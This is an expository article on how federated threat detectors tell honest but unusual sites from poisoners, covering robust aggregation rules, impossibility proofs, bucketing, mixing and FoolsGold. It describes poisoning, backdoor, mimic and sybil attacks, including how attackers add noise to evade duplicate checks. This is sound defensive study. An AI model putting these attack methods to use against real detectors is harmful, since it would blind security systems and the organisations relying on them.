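# Telling honest but unusual sites from malicious ones in federated threat detection

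## Federated threat detection and the site that looks like an attacker

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. In computer security, the model is usually an intrusion detector, which classifies network traffic as benign or hostile, or a malware detector, which does the same for programs. Each participant, or site, may be a company, a network or a single device. It trains the model on its own records and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates into a shared global model. This appeals to security teams because a good detector needs many labelled examples of attacks, but few organisations have them and few will share their traffic logs.

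The server never sees the data, so it cannot check an update against the records that produced it. A malicious site can exploit this by sending an update designed to make the detector miss attacks, known as poisoning. Most defences look for updates that lie far from the others. But if one hospital in a federation is the first to meet a new worm, its update will also lie far from the others, and it is the update the rest of the federation most needs. It is difficult to keep the hospital's update while rejecting the attacker's.

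### One round of training

Google researchers introduced the method for mobile phones: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave it its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. Busnel and Lavaur, in *Federated Learning and Network Security*, describe the same cycle for an intrusion detector. The server sends the current parameters $w_t$ to the sites. Site $k$ trains on its $n_k$ local examples, say a day of labelled traffic, and arrives at its own version $w_{t+1}^k$. It returns the result, and the server takes an average in which each site counts in proportion to its number of examples:

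$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}=w_t+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k,\qquad \Delta_k=w_{t+1}^k-w_t .$$

Here $K$ is the number of sites taking part, $n$ is the total number of their examples and $\Delta_k$ is site $k$'s update. The server sends out the new model and the cycle repeats, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes "cross-silo" federations, typically of 2 to 100 organisations, from "cross-device" ones, which may have up to ten billion phones or sensors. An organisation is identifiable, takes part in most rounds and can carry information from one round to the next. A device will probably take part only once, and the server has no identifier with which to recognise it again. An attacker who controls one organisation among ten can act in every round, while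 one who controls a single phone among millions may achieve nothing. An honest site with rare data also has enough influence to matter in a small federation, but there the operator can at least ask the site's security team what happened.

Busnel and Lavaur write that collaborative intrusion detection mostly belongs to the small kind, although detectors that run on individual computers could move it towards the large kind. Federations of organisations are still uncommon in any field. Kuo, Yadav and Smith interviewed 21 people with experience of such federations for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) and found that adoption was limited. The obstacles included trust between the parties and legal questions. Researchers who test defences therefore tend to divide public datasets among simulated sites.

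### Why security data differ from site to site

If someone assigned all the examples to sites at random, each site would hold a small but fair sample of the whole. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or IID. McMahan and colleagues call every other case "non-IID", including the extreme one in which the error on a site's own data is an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over all the data.

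Security data are non-IID for several reasons, some more harmful than others. Lavaur, Busnel and colleagues, in *Metrics and Strategies for Adversarial Mitigation in Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection*, note that networks differ in architecture, services and protocols. Benign traffic in a factory full of industrial controllers therefore looks very different from benign traffic in a bank. Sites also attract different attacks, so one may have thousands of examples of password guessing and none of data theft. Thein, Shiraishi and Morii (2024), in *Personalized federated learning-based intrusion detection system*, note that some Internet of Things devices (networked cameras, doorbells, thermostats) may record only attack traffic and others only normal traffic, since not every device gets infected.

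Timing can also make an honest site look malicious. Until a new malware family spreads, one site may hold every existing example. That site's updates, after resembling those of its peers for months, then change overnight. Updates from a site that an intruder had just taken over would show the same pattern. Lavaur and colleagues state that, more generally, methods comparing updates for similarity struggle to distinguish malicious contributions from legitimate ones that are merely different.

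### What a poisoner does

The simplest attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes the labels on the traffic records before training but leaves the records themselves alone. Changing "benign" to "attack" makes the detector raise constant false alarms, while the reverse makes it let intrusions through. In direct model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters instead of the data. Thein and colleagues simulate this by multiplying the update by −1, which moves the global model in the opposite direction, or by setting every parameter to the same number.

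A backdoor makes the model err on inputs that the attacker has chosen, such as traffic with a certain pattern, and leaves its accuracy elsewhere intact. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tested this on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. An attacker who manipulated the models of 8 participants reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor task, while one who could only tamper with training data needed to control 400 participants to reach the same accuracy. Theorists use the term Byzantine site for all these cases, meaning a site that may send anything at all, through malice or fault.

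In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors on "edge-case" inputs, which a model would normally classify correctly but which rarely occur. Few honest sites hold such inputs, so few honest updates counteract the backdoor. Attempts to filter out the attackers also filtered out users whose data were simply diverse. This is hard to avoid because both kinds of site train on inputs that other sites lack. They differ in whether their labels are true, but the labels never leave the site.

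### The basic robust rules

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single Byzantine site can force any result it likes under any fixed weighted sum of the updates, including a plain average, provided it knows what the other sites have sent. The site sends an update that cancels the others' contribution and adds its own target. Researchers have therefore replaced the average with robust aggregation rules, which limit what a minority of sites can do. The formulas below use $m$ for the number of sites and $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m$ for their updates.

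The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $j$ the server lines up the $m$ values it has received and takes the middle one:

$$g_j=\operatorname{median}\{\Delta_{1,j},\dots,\Delta_{m,j}\}.$$

The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The server discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the set $U_j$ that remains:

$$g_j=\frac{1}{(1-2\beta)m}\sum_{x\in U_j}x .$$

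Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that, for well-behaved loss functions, the trimmed mean achieves the best possible error rate, up to logarithmic factors. The median does too if each site has enough data.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire, works on whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ sites are Byzantine and gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

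$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert\Delta_i-\Delta_j\rVert^2 .$$

Krum then adopts the single update with the lowest score and drops the rest. Its guarantee requires $2f+2<m$. A variant, multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to all the updates:

$$g=\arg\min_z\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k\lVert z-\Delta_k\rVert ,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of site $k$. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, applied it to the sites' models; applied to their updates it gives the same answer, shifted by $w_t$. It holds up as long as the corrupted sites carry less than half the total weight.

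Norm clipping leaves the average in place and caps each site's influence. The server picks a maximum length $M$ and shrinks any longer update to that length, keeping its direction. In the form that *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives, each update becomes

$$\frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\lVert\Delta_k\rVert_2/M)} .$$

The proofs behind these rules assume that honest sites draw their data from the same distribution, which is not true of security data. Yin and colleagues assume that every machine draws its examples from one distribution, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from a common source. Pillutla and colleagues assume identical data across devices when they prove that training converges. Their bound for a single round doesn't need this assumption, but it grows with the squared distance between the ideal model and the farthest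 honest site, so one honest outlier is enough to loosen it. Blanchard and colleagues also list "biases in the way the data samples are distributed" among the causes of Byzantine failure, which would make the hospital with the worm a fault to mask.

All of this also requires a server that can see individual updates. Many federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined total, so the server cannot compare one update with another. The geometric median is a partial exception, since Pillutla and colleagues approximate it from repeated secure averages, though this takes three times as much communication.

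### Ten sites and one worm

Suppose ten honest sites of equal size train a detector together, and one of its parameters responds to the traffic of a particular worm. Nine sites have never encountered the worm and send 0 for this parameter. The tenth has encountered it and sends 10.

The mean is 1, so it keeps a tenth of the signal. The median is 0, and so is the geometric median, which equals the ordinary median for points on a line. The trimmed mean with $\beta=0.1$ drops one 0 and the 10, and is also 0. Under Krum with $f=1$, each site that sent 0 has seven neighbours at distance zero and scores 0, while the tenth site scores $7\times 10^2=700$, so the server adopts 0. Setting $f=0$, which assumes there are no attackers, gives the same result because each of the nine still has eight identical neighbours and scores 0.

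The gap widens over repeated rounds. Suppose that local training at nine sites never changes this parameter, while training at the tenth always returns it to 10. Under the mean, the global value goes from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and reaches about 6.5 after ten rounds. Under the median, it is still 0 after a thousand rounds. With norm clipping at $M=1$ and averaging, it rises by 0.1 a round and reaches 1 after ten. Clipping slows the worm's effect on the global model, whereas the median and Krum block it until the worm has spread. The median doesn't move until at least five of the ten sites have been hit, which is late for a warning.

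If the tenth site is instead an attacker who sends 10 to corrupt the parameter, every number above stays the same. No rule that uses only these ten values can therefore treat the two cases differently. A formal proof extends this result well beyond toy examples.

Real updates have thousands or millions of parameters, and the nine honest sites would never agree exactly, so the effect may not be this clear-cut. Thein and colleagues showed in an experiment how large it can get in a working detector. They took traffic from nine commercial Internet of Things devices infected with the Mirai and BASHLITE botnets and divided it among 20 simulated sites. Half the sites received only benign traffic, and the other half received the attack samples. The results below come from the run with no poisoner. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks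 caught). The last column is calculated from the other two and the make-up of the test data.

| Rule used by the server | Accuracy | F1 | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.979 | 0.977 | about 97% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.745 | 0.628 | about 46% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.781 | 0.698 | about 54% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.778 | 0.693 | about 53% |
| FL-Defender | 0.529 | 0 | none |

FL-Defender is a detection system that measures the angle between each site's last-layer parameters and a central point. According to Thein and colleagues, it treated honest sites that held attack samples as anomalies and reduced their influence until the global model had learned almost nothing about attacks. The global model labelled every test sample benign, so its accuracy of 0.529 equals the benign share of the test data (90,000 of 170,000 samples).

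These results need caution because the server had configured the trimmed mean and multi-Krum for roughly 30% poisoners, so part of their loss came from guarding against an attack that did not happen. The attack traffic was also not rare, since half the sites had it. When the same team split the data randomly but still unevenly, every rule stayed above 0.97 without an attacker, so the kind of difference between sites matters as much as the amount. The team's own system, which changes local training as well as the server's filter, reached 0.987 on the hard split.

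When 30% of the sites relabelled benign traffic as attacks, accuracy on the hard split rose from 0.745 to 0.854 for the median and from 0.781 to 0.966 for the trimmed mean. The poisoners probably pushed the model towards predicting "attack", which offset the influence of the benign-only half. A defence can therefore score higher under attack than without an attack, and an evaluation that reports only the attacked runs will miss the damage the defence does to honest sites.

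Later defences use more information than these rules do. Busnel and Lavaur group the defences by the source of that information: the server's own test data, a comparison of the updates, or the sites' tests of one another's models.

### What a fair test has to measure

Overall accuracy is close to useless for this problem. Suppose 300 of a million network flows, or 0.03%, belong to one kind of intrusion. Detector A passes all 300 as benign and gets everything else right, for an accuracy of 99.97%. Detector B catches all 300 but mislabels 1,000 of the other flows, for an accuracy of 99.90%. Detector A ranks higher even though it misses the intrusion entirely. A robust rule that erases the class altogether lowers the federation's accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, less than many experiments would vary between random starts.

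Rare-class recall brings the loss into view. For a class $c$ it is

$$\text{recall}_c=\frac{\text{samples of }c\text{ that the detector catches}}{\text{all samples of }c\text{ in the test data}},$$

which is 0 for detector A and 1 for detector B. It needs the false alarms alongside it, since a detector that flags everything also has a recall of 1. If all 1,000 of B's errors are alarms for this intrusion, only 300 of its 1,300 alarms are real. It also needs enough samples. A test set of 100,000 flows would contain about 30 of the class, and each one caught or missed would move the recall by more than three percentage points.

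Attack success rate measures how often the poisoner causes the intended error, but papers define it differently. Sagar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, define it as the probability that the attack makes the model misclassify the target labels. For label flipping, Thein and colleagues divide the number of test samples assigned to the attacker's target class by the number in the source class. For direct model poisoning, they divide the total number of false positives and false negatives by the size of the test set, which is the ordinary error rate. By this definition, the median's run without any poisoner would have an attack success rate of 26%. Such a figure means little unless the same defence's result on honest sites is reported alongside it.

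Wrongful exclusion is the share of honest sites whose updates the server drops or heavily down-weights as if they were malicious. Like accuracy, an average over all honest sites hides how the defence treats the unusual ones. If one honest site in a hundred holds the rare malware family and the defence removes only that site in every round, the average is 1% even though that site's own exclusion rate is 100%.

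Exclusion can also be partial. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a defence against backdoors, keeps a flagged site in the federation but replaces its "critical" layers, where the malicious signal concentrates, with those of the most similar trusted site. The stated reason for not replacing the whole model is that doing so would discard legitimate local knowledge. An honest site flagged by mistake would therefore keep most of its model. But if its critical layers held what it had learned about a new worm, that knowledge would be lost from its contribution while the server's records still listed the site as taking part.

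## A proof that the server cannot always tell, and the bucketing remedy

In the ten-site example, the server could not tell an honest site from an attacker because both sent the same number. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) generalized this result in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proving that when honest sites differ, some error remains however long the server trains and whatever rule it uses. They also measured how much worse the standard rules perform on uneven data, and proposed a partial remedy in which the server averages updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule.

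### Two worlds with the same updates

Suppose that up to a share $\delta$ of the sites are malicious and the server does not know which. Site $i$ has a loss $f_i(x)$, which measures how badly a model with parameters $x$ does on that site's data. The server wants to minimise $f$, the average loss of the honest sites $\mathcal G$. The gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ is the direction in which site $i$'s loss rises fastest, so an honest update points roughly the opposite way. The heterogeneity bound $\zeta^2$ limits how far the honest gradients may spread around their average:

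$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\lVert\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\le\zeta^2\qquad\text{for all }x .$$

The last ingredient is the strong-convexity constant $\mu$, the least curvature the losses may have. Moving a distance $r$ from the optimum costs at least $\mu r^2/2$. The theorem states that for any training algorithm there is a set of sites within these limits on which the algorithm's output $\hat x$ satisfies

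$$\mathbb E[f(\hat x)]-f^\star\ \ge\ \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right),$$

where $f^\star$ is the lowest possible honest loss and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor.

Suppose ten sites train a model with one parameter, $x$. Nine sites have the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and the tenth has $(x-10)^2/2$, which is lowest at 10. If all ten are honest, the average loss is $(x-1)^2/2+4.5$ and the best value of $x$ is 1. If the tenth is malicious and only pretends to have this loss, the average over the honest sites is $x^2/2$ and the best value is 0. The server receives the same replies in both cases, however many rounds it runs, so it cannot tell them apart and must give the same answer in both.

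An answer of $x$ exceeds the minimum by $(x-1)^2/2$ if the tenth site is honest and by $x^2/2$ if it is malicious. These two amounts add up to at least 0.25, so one of them is at least 0.125. The answer 0.5 makes both exactly 0.125, and any other answer makes one of them larger. Picking an answer at random does not help, because the sum is at least 0.25 for every $x$ the server might draw.

To compare this with the theorem, take the world in which all ten are honest. The average gradient is $x-1$. Nine sites lie at distance 1 from it and the tenth at distance 9, so $\zeta^2=(9\times1+81)/10=9$. With $\delta=0.1$ and $\mu=1$,

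$$\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{8\mu(1-\delta)}=\frac{0.1\times 9}{8\times 0.9}=0.125 .$$

The same calculation with other shares, distances and curvatures gives the formula on the left, which is of order $\delta\zeta^2/\mu$. Karimireddy and colleagues' printed proof has a 4 where their functions give an 8, but this does not affect the theorem, which concerns only the order.

In this example, if all ten sites are honest and the server answers 0.5 instead of 1, the loss falls by 0.375 at each of the nine ordinary sites and rises by 4.625 at the tenth. The median answers 0, which is the best answer if the tenth site is malicious but raises the average loss by 0.5 if it is honest. The mean answers 1, which is best if the tenth site is honest but not if it is malicious.

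The attacker in the proof trains correctly on invented data in every round, so observing it for a hundred rounds gives the server no more information than observing it for one.

### Rare digits with no attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues tested how ordinary rules behave on ordinary data, which a worst-case theorem does not show. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and thinned it until each digit was about half as common as the one before it. This made the most common digit about 500 times as common as the rarest. They then sorted the images by digit and divided them in order among 24 sites, none of which was malicious. At these proportions, the five rarest digits all end up at a single site.

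Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.75%. Krum reached 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%, although all three scored above 97% when every site's data came from the same distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues thinned the test images in the same way as the training images, so a model that recognized only the two most common digits would score about 75%, and one that recognized three would score about 88%. They conclude that the models trained with the robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits.

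They explain that these rules are designed to return a typical update, and here no update is typical. If 51 sites send +1 and 50 send −1, the mean is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return +1. Larger training batches do not help, because the differences between sites are real and, unlike noise, do not average out.

The averaged model must have learned something from the site with the rare digits, since it misclassified only 1.25% of the test images and the five rarest digits make up about 3%. It could still have misclassified every image of the three rarest digits, which make up about 0.7%. The test set would have contained only one or two images of the rarest digit, too few to measure its recall.

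### The mimic attack

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed the mimic attack, which exploits this weakness by having every malicious site copy the update of one honest site. The attackers spend roughly the first pass through the data finding the direction in which honest updates vary most, and then copy the site that lies farthest along it. This gives that site's data too much weight and the other sites' data too little.

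With 5 malicious sites among 25 and equal numbers of each digit, the attack cut accuracy to 37.33% for Krum, 64.27% for the median and 78.93% for the geometric median. Averaging, which has no defence, scored 92.73%. When the sites' data were alike, every rule stayed above 90%.

The attack could suppress a warning in a threat detector. Suppose the worm has reached six of the ten sites, so the median for its parameter has risen to 10. Three attackers then join and copy a site the worm has not reached. The server now has seven 0s and six 10s, and the median falls back to 0, even though every value matches one sent by an honest site. A server that looked for exact duplicates would catch this version, but the attackers could evade that check by adding a little noise to each copy.

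### Bucketing

As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose adding a step before the robust rule. In each round, the server shuffles the updates, splits them into buckets of $s$ and averages each bucket. It then applies Krum, a median or another robust rule to the $\lceil n/s\rceil$ averages, where $n$ is the number of sites. The averages are more alike than the original updates (their expected squared distance falls by a factor of $s$), so a rule that looks for a typical value is more likely to find a fair one.

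Suppose three of the ten sites have encountered the worm and send 10, while the other seven send 0. The plain median is 0. With $s=2$ there are five buckets, and in two-thirds of shuffles the three worm sites fall in different buckets. The bucket averages are then 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, with a median of 5. In the other third, two worm sites share a bucket and the median is 0. Over many rounds the median averages 3.3, close to the true mean of 3.

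If only one site has encountered the worm, however, one bucket averages 5, the other four average 0, and the median is 0 in every shuffle. The median is also always 0 with two such sites. Bucketing lets a new attack register once it has hit three sites instead of five, but it doesn't help the first site hit.

In the test without attackers, buckets of two raised Krum's accuracy from 89.90% to 93.27%, the median's from 80.36% to 95.59% and the geometric median's from 82.60% to 97.34%. Karimireddy and colleagues say that bucketing allowed the rules to learn the rare classes. The overall scores cannot confirm this, because a model that recognised only the five most common digits would score about 97%. Much of the gain may have come from the fourth and fifth digits, and the models may still not have learned most of what only the last site held. Under the mimic attack, bucketing raised Krum's accuracy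 to 53.15%, the median's to 78.60% and the geometric median's to 91.17%.

Bucketing lets one malicious update spoil its whole bucket, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of up to $s$, the bucket size. Five attackers among 25 sites are 20%, but if they land in different buckets of two, they spoil 5 of 13 buckets, or 38%. A rule that withstands attackers at up to half the sites withstands them at only up to a quarter when $s=2$. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 20 sites, the standard rules failed with more than 4 attackers when bucketing was used but tolerated at least 6 without it.

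### Why centred clipping did well

One robust rule in these tests hardly suffered. Centred clipping scored 98.78% without attackers, level with averaging, and 91.53% under the mimic attack. It starts from a guess $v$ at the right answer and shortens any update that lies farther than a radius $\tau$ from the guess:

$$g=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\Delta_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i-v\rVert}\right).$$

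The rule discards no update, so a lone site keeps some influence. Each site pulls the result in its own direction by at most $\tau/n$. With $v=0$, the rule is the same as norm clipping followed by averaging.

If no honest update lies farther than $\tau$ from the guess, centred clipping without attackers is the same as averaging, which may explain much of its score. The right $\tau$ depends on how far honest updates spread, which is unknown to the server. Karimireddy and colleagues used a rule of thumb to set it and named automatic tuning as an open problem.

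Each attacker has the same pull of $\tau/n$. Wang and colleagues proved that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, a standard compromise between squared and absolute distance, and that outliers bias the result more as heterogeneity and the number of attackers grow. Centred clipping's reputation rests partly on tests against attacks that used small vectors. In one attack Karimireddy and colleagues used, malicious sites sent the honest average reversed and shrunk to a tenth of its size. When Wang and colleagues made the attackers' vectors larger than the honest updates, the Huber version fell to 32.28% on the digits with 5 attackers among 20 sites.

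The rule they propose instead, based on a truncated-quadratic loss, gives full weight to updates within a threshold and none to those beyond it. With the same 5 attackers, its worst score over six attacks was 95.03%, compared with 88.08% for the next best rule. But it also ignores an honest outlier beyond the threshold, as it would the tenth site in the example. This may lower its score even in their own tests. With 6 attackers and 70% of the data sorted by digit, the new rule scored 92.64% under the mimic attack, while the Huber version scored 95.67%.

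### Nearest-neighbour mixing and the limits of any robust rule

How well bucketing works depends on how the updates happen to be shuffled. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) removes this randomness with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, itself included, where $f$ is the number of attackers the server wants to withstand. The server then applies the robust rule to these averages.

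They tested bucketing on the digits with 17 sites, 4 of them malicious, and very uneven data. The table gives each method's worst accuracy over five attacks, using the highest accuracy reached in each training run. Averaging with no malicious sites reached 98.03%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
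| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

Mixing clearly beats bucketing here, and the geometric median did worse with bucketing than without it. But Wang and colleagues found that, with 30% attackers, rules with mixing failed once more than 80% of the data was sorted by digit, because an honest update's nearest neighbours then often include malicious ones.

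None of this rescues the lone site. With $f=1$ in the ten-site example, mixing leaves the nine 0s unchanged and turns the 10 into 10/9, and the median of the mixed values is still 0. The reason lies in the guarantee that Allouah and colleagues ask of a robust rule $F$. For every group $S$ of $n-f$ updates, any of which might be the honest ones, the output must satisfy

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_n)-\bar \Delta_S\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert \Delta_i-\bar \Delta_S\rVert^2 ,$$

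where $\bar \Delta_S$ is the group's average and $\kappa$ is a constant, smaller for better rules. The nine sites that sent 0 form such a group. They agree exactly, so the right-hand side is zero and the output has to be 0. Every rule that meets this definition must therefore erase the tenth site. Real updates never agree exactly, which leaves some room, but the room depends on how much the majority disagree among themselves and not on how valuable the outlier is.

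Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) sharpened the theorem in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*. They split the error into a part that shrinks as the sites compute more gradients and a "Byzantine" part that never vanishes. They proved lower bounds on both parts and, for the non-convex losses typical of neural networks, gave a method that matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors.

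Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, examined how robust rules perform when nobody attacks. With 17 honest sites holding very uneven digit data, the rules performed worse than averaging. Momentum, in which each site sends a running average of its recent gradients, removed most of the shortfall caused by random noise but did not remove the shortfall caused by differences between sites.

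### Can a larger model escape?

Karimireddy and colleagues did find a way round their own theorem. They replaced the fixed bound $\zeta^2$ with one that shrinks as training succeeds:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal G}\lVert\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f(x)\rVert^2\le B^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

At the optimum the average gradient is zero, so under this bound every honest site's gradient is zero too. One model then suits all the sites, which is plausible if it has enough parameters to fit all their data. Honest updates shrink together towards the end of training, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out. The unavoidable error disappears if $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $c$ depends on the robust rule. In the experiments, $B^2$ fell as the network grew.

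For the worm, this means giving the model a separate parameter $w$ that matters only for worm traffic. The nine ordinary sites have no such traffic, so $w$ does not affect their losses, while the tenth has the loss $(w-10)^2/2$. Setting $w=10$ now minimizes every site's loss with respect to $w$, which removes the conflict. But the average gradient is only $(w-10)/10$, because nine of the ten gradients are zero. The spread around it is $0.09(w-10)^2$, nine times the square of the average, so $B^2=9$. In general, if $k$ of $h$ honest sites hold the rare class, then $B^2=h/k-1$.

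That is a large value. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, studied bounds of the form $G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$, where $G^2$ is the part that does not shrink. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error over all such problems unless the malicious share is below $1/(2+B^2)$. With $B^2=h/k-1$ and $h+f$ sites in all, this condition simplifies to

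$$f<k .$$

The guarantee holds only if there are fewer attackers than honest sites that have the rare class. If only one honest site has it, the guarantee fails with even one attacker.

A direct argument gives the same result. Suppose a malicious eleventh site pulls $w$ towards −10, as if worm traffic were harmless. The nine ordinary sites send 0 for this parameter whatever its value, so only the malicious site and the honest unusual site give the server any information about it. If those two swapped roles, the server would receive the same set of updates, so it cannot tell which is honest. Adding more ordinary sites does not help, because they also send 0.

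If a site has only a handful of samples, a large network can memorise them, bring the site's training loss to zero, and still fail to recognise the next variant. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, worked out how $B^2$ depends on sample size when the model is a regression. It falls in inverse proportion to the number of fresh samples each site draws per round, and their guarantee holds only above a minimum number. In the linear case, the error from noisy labels grows with the number of parameters, so a larger model needs more samples. The error from real differences between honest sites remains however many samples they draw.

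Toso and colleagues also assume that inputs vary equally in every direction at every honest site. This assumption fails when only one site in a federation sees worm traffic, so their more favorable result for $B^2$ does not apply there.

In some cases no model, however large, fits every site. One company's administrators may use a remote-access tool every day, while another company sees it only in break-ins. If the traffic looks identical, the two sites will label the same input differently. Their gradients will then differ even at the best shared model, and Allouah and colleagues point out that $G^2$ cannot be smaller than the spread of the gradients at that model.

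### What the theorem leaves open

The proof works because the server receives the same information whether the tenth site is honest or not. It does not apply to a server with other evidence that distinguishes the two cases. Karimireddy and colleagues mention earlier methods that overcome differences between sites when the server holds the entire training set, but set them aside because standard federated learning does not allow this. Ruan and colleagues likewise exclude methods that use clean data to score each site's trustworthiness, since the server often has none.

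A security company that runs a federation may well have validation data. If the data include a labelled sample of the worm, the company can test whether the tenth site's update helps to detect it. But data with no trace of the worm would give the same result in both worlds, and the company is likely to have only such data when an attack is new.

Identities can also help if they come with evidence the operator can check, such as a copy of the hospital's suspicious file. A record of good behaviour in earlier rounds is weaker evidence, since an attacker can behave well in those rounds and attack later.

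The theorem also assumes the worst attacker, one who sends exactly what some honest site might have sent. Many real attackers will be clumsier, and a server may catch them by the pattern of their updates. Finally, the theorem bounds only the average loss of one shared model. Karimireddy and colleagues leave backdoors as an open problem, and a server that gave different sites different models would not have to make the same compromise.

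## FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight, which compare sites' updates

A server can catch careless attackers from their updates alone if its designers guessed correctly what malicious updates look like. FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight are based on different guesses. FoolsGold lowers the weight of sites whose updates closely resemble one another, on the theory that one attacker controls them all. FLAME drops every site outside the majority group. DeepSight looks for models that seem to have been trained on very uniform data. All three work without validation data, and each can wrongly penalize a different kind of honest site.

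### FoolsGold: attackers resemble one another

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed FoolsGold to stop an attacker who joins a federation under many false identities, called sybils (*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, 2018). The sybils share one goal, so their updates should point in much the same direction, unlike those of honest sites, which hold different data.

The FoolsGold paper first showed how few sybils, or fake sites, an attacker needs. Ten honest sites each held images of one handwritten digit, and each sybil held 1s labelled as 7s. The model misread 35.9% of the 1s as 7s with one sybil and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%. Honest sites outnumbered the sybils ten to two, but only one honest site held correctly labelled 1s. A company that is the only one to have seen a rare attack is just as easy to outvote.

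FoolsGold computes a weight for each site in every round:

1. The server adds up all the updates that site $i$ has sent so far, $H_i=\sum_t\Delta_{i,t}$. Random variation between rounds partly cancels in the sum.
2. For each pair of sites it computes the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two sums point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles: $$c_{ij}=\frac{H_i\cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i\rVert\,\lVert H_j\rVert}.$$ It can give more weight to the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
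3. It records each site's closest match, $v_i=\max_{j\neq i}c_{ij}$.
4. If $v_j>v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this "pardoning". It protects an honest site that happens to resemble a sybil, because the sybil will resemble its fellow sybils even more.
5. It sets $\alpha_i=1-\max_{j\neq i} c_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest, so that at least one site has a weight of 1.
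6. It pushes the weights towards the extremes with $$\alpha_i\leftarrow\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right),$$ setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

The server then adds $\sum_i\alpha_i\Delta_i$ to the global model. The setting $\kappa$ controls how sharp the last step is, and the experiments used $\kappa=1$. At that value, if at least one site resembles no other, a site keeps all its influence when its highest similarity is below about 0.38 and loses all of it above about 0.62.

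Suppose an honest site has a similarity of 0.5 to a sybil, which has a similarity of 0.95 to another sybil. Pardoning reduces the honest site's similarity from 0.5 to 0.26, which raises its weight from 0.5 to 1. The two sybils have the same highest similarity, 0.95, so neither is pardoned and both end with a weight of 0.

### FoolsGold on intrusion data

The intrusion test used KDDCup99, an old benchmark of network traffic with 494,020 records in 23 classes. Fung and colleagues created 23 honest sites and gave each one an entire class. The classes range from more than 280,000 examples to as few as 5. The attackers relabelled rare intrusions, about 2% of the data, as normal traffic. The attack rate is the share of targeted samples that the model assigns to the attacker's label.

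FoolsGold stopped a group of five sybils. It also stopped attackers who relabelled five kinds of intrusion as normal at the same time. When the sybils mixed correctly labelled data with their poisoned data to look more honest, the attack rate was still 0.

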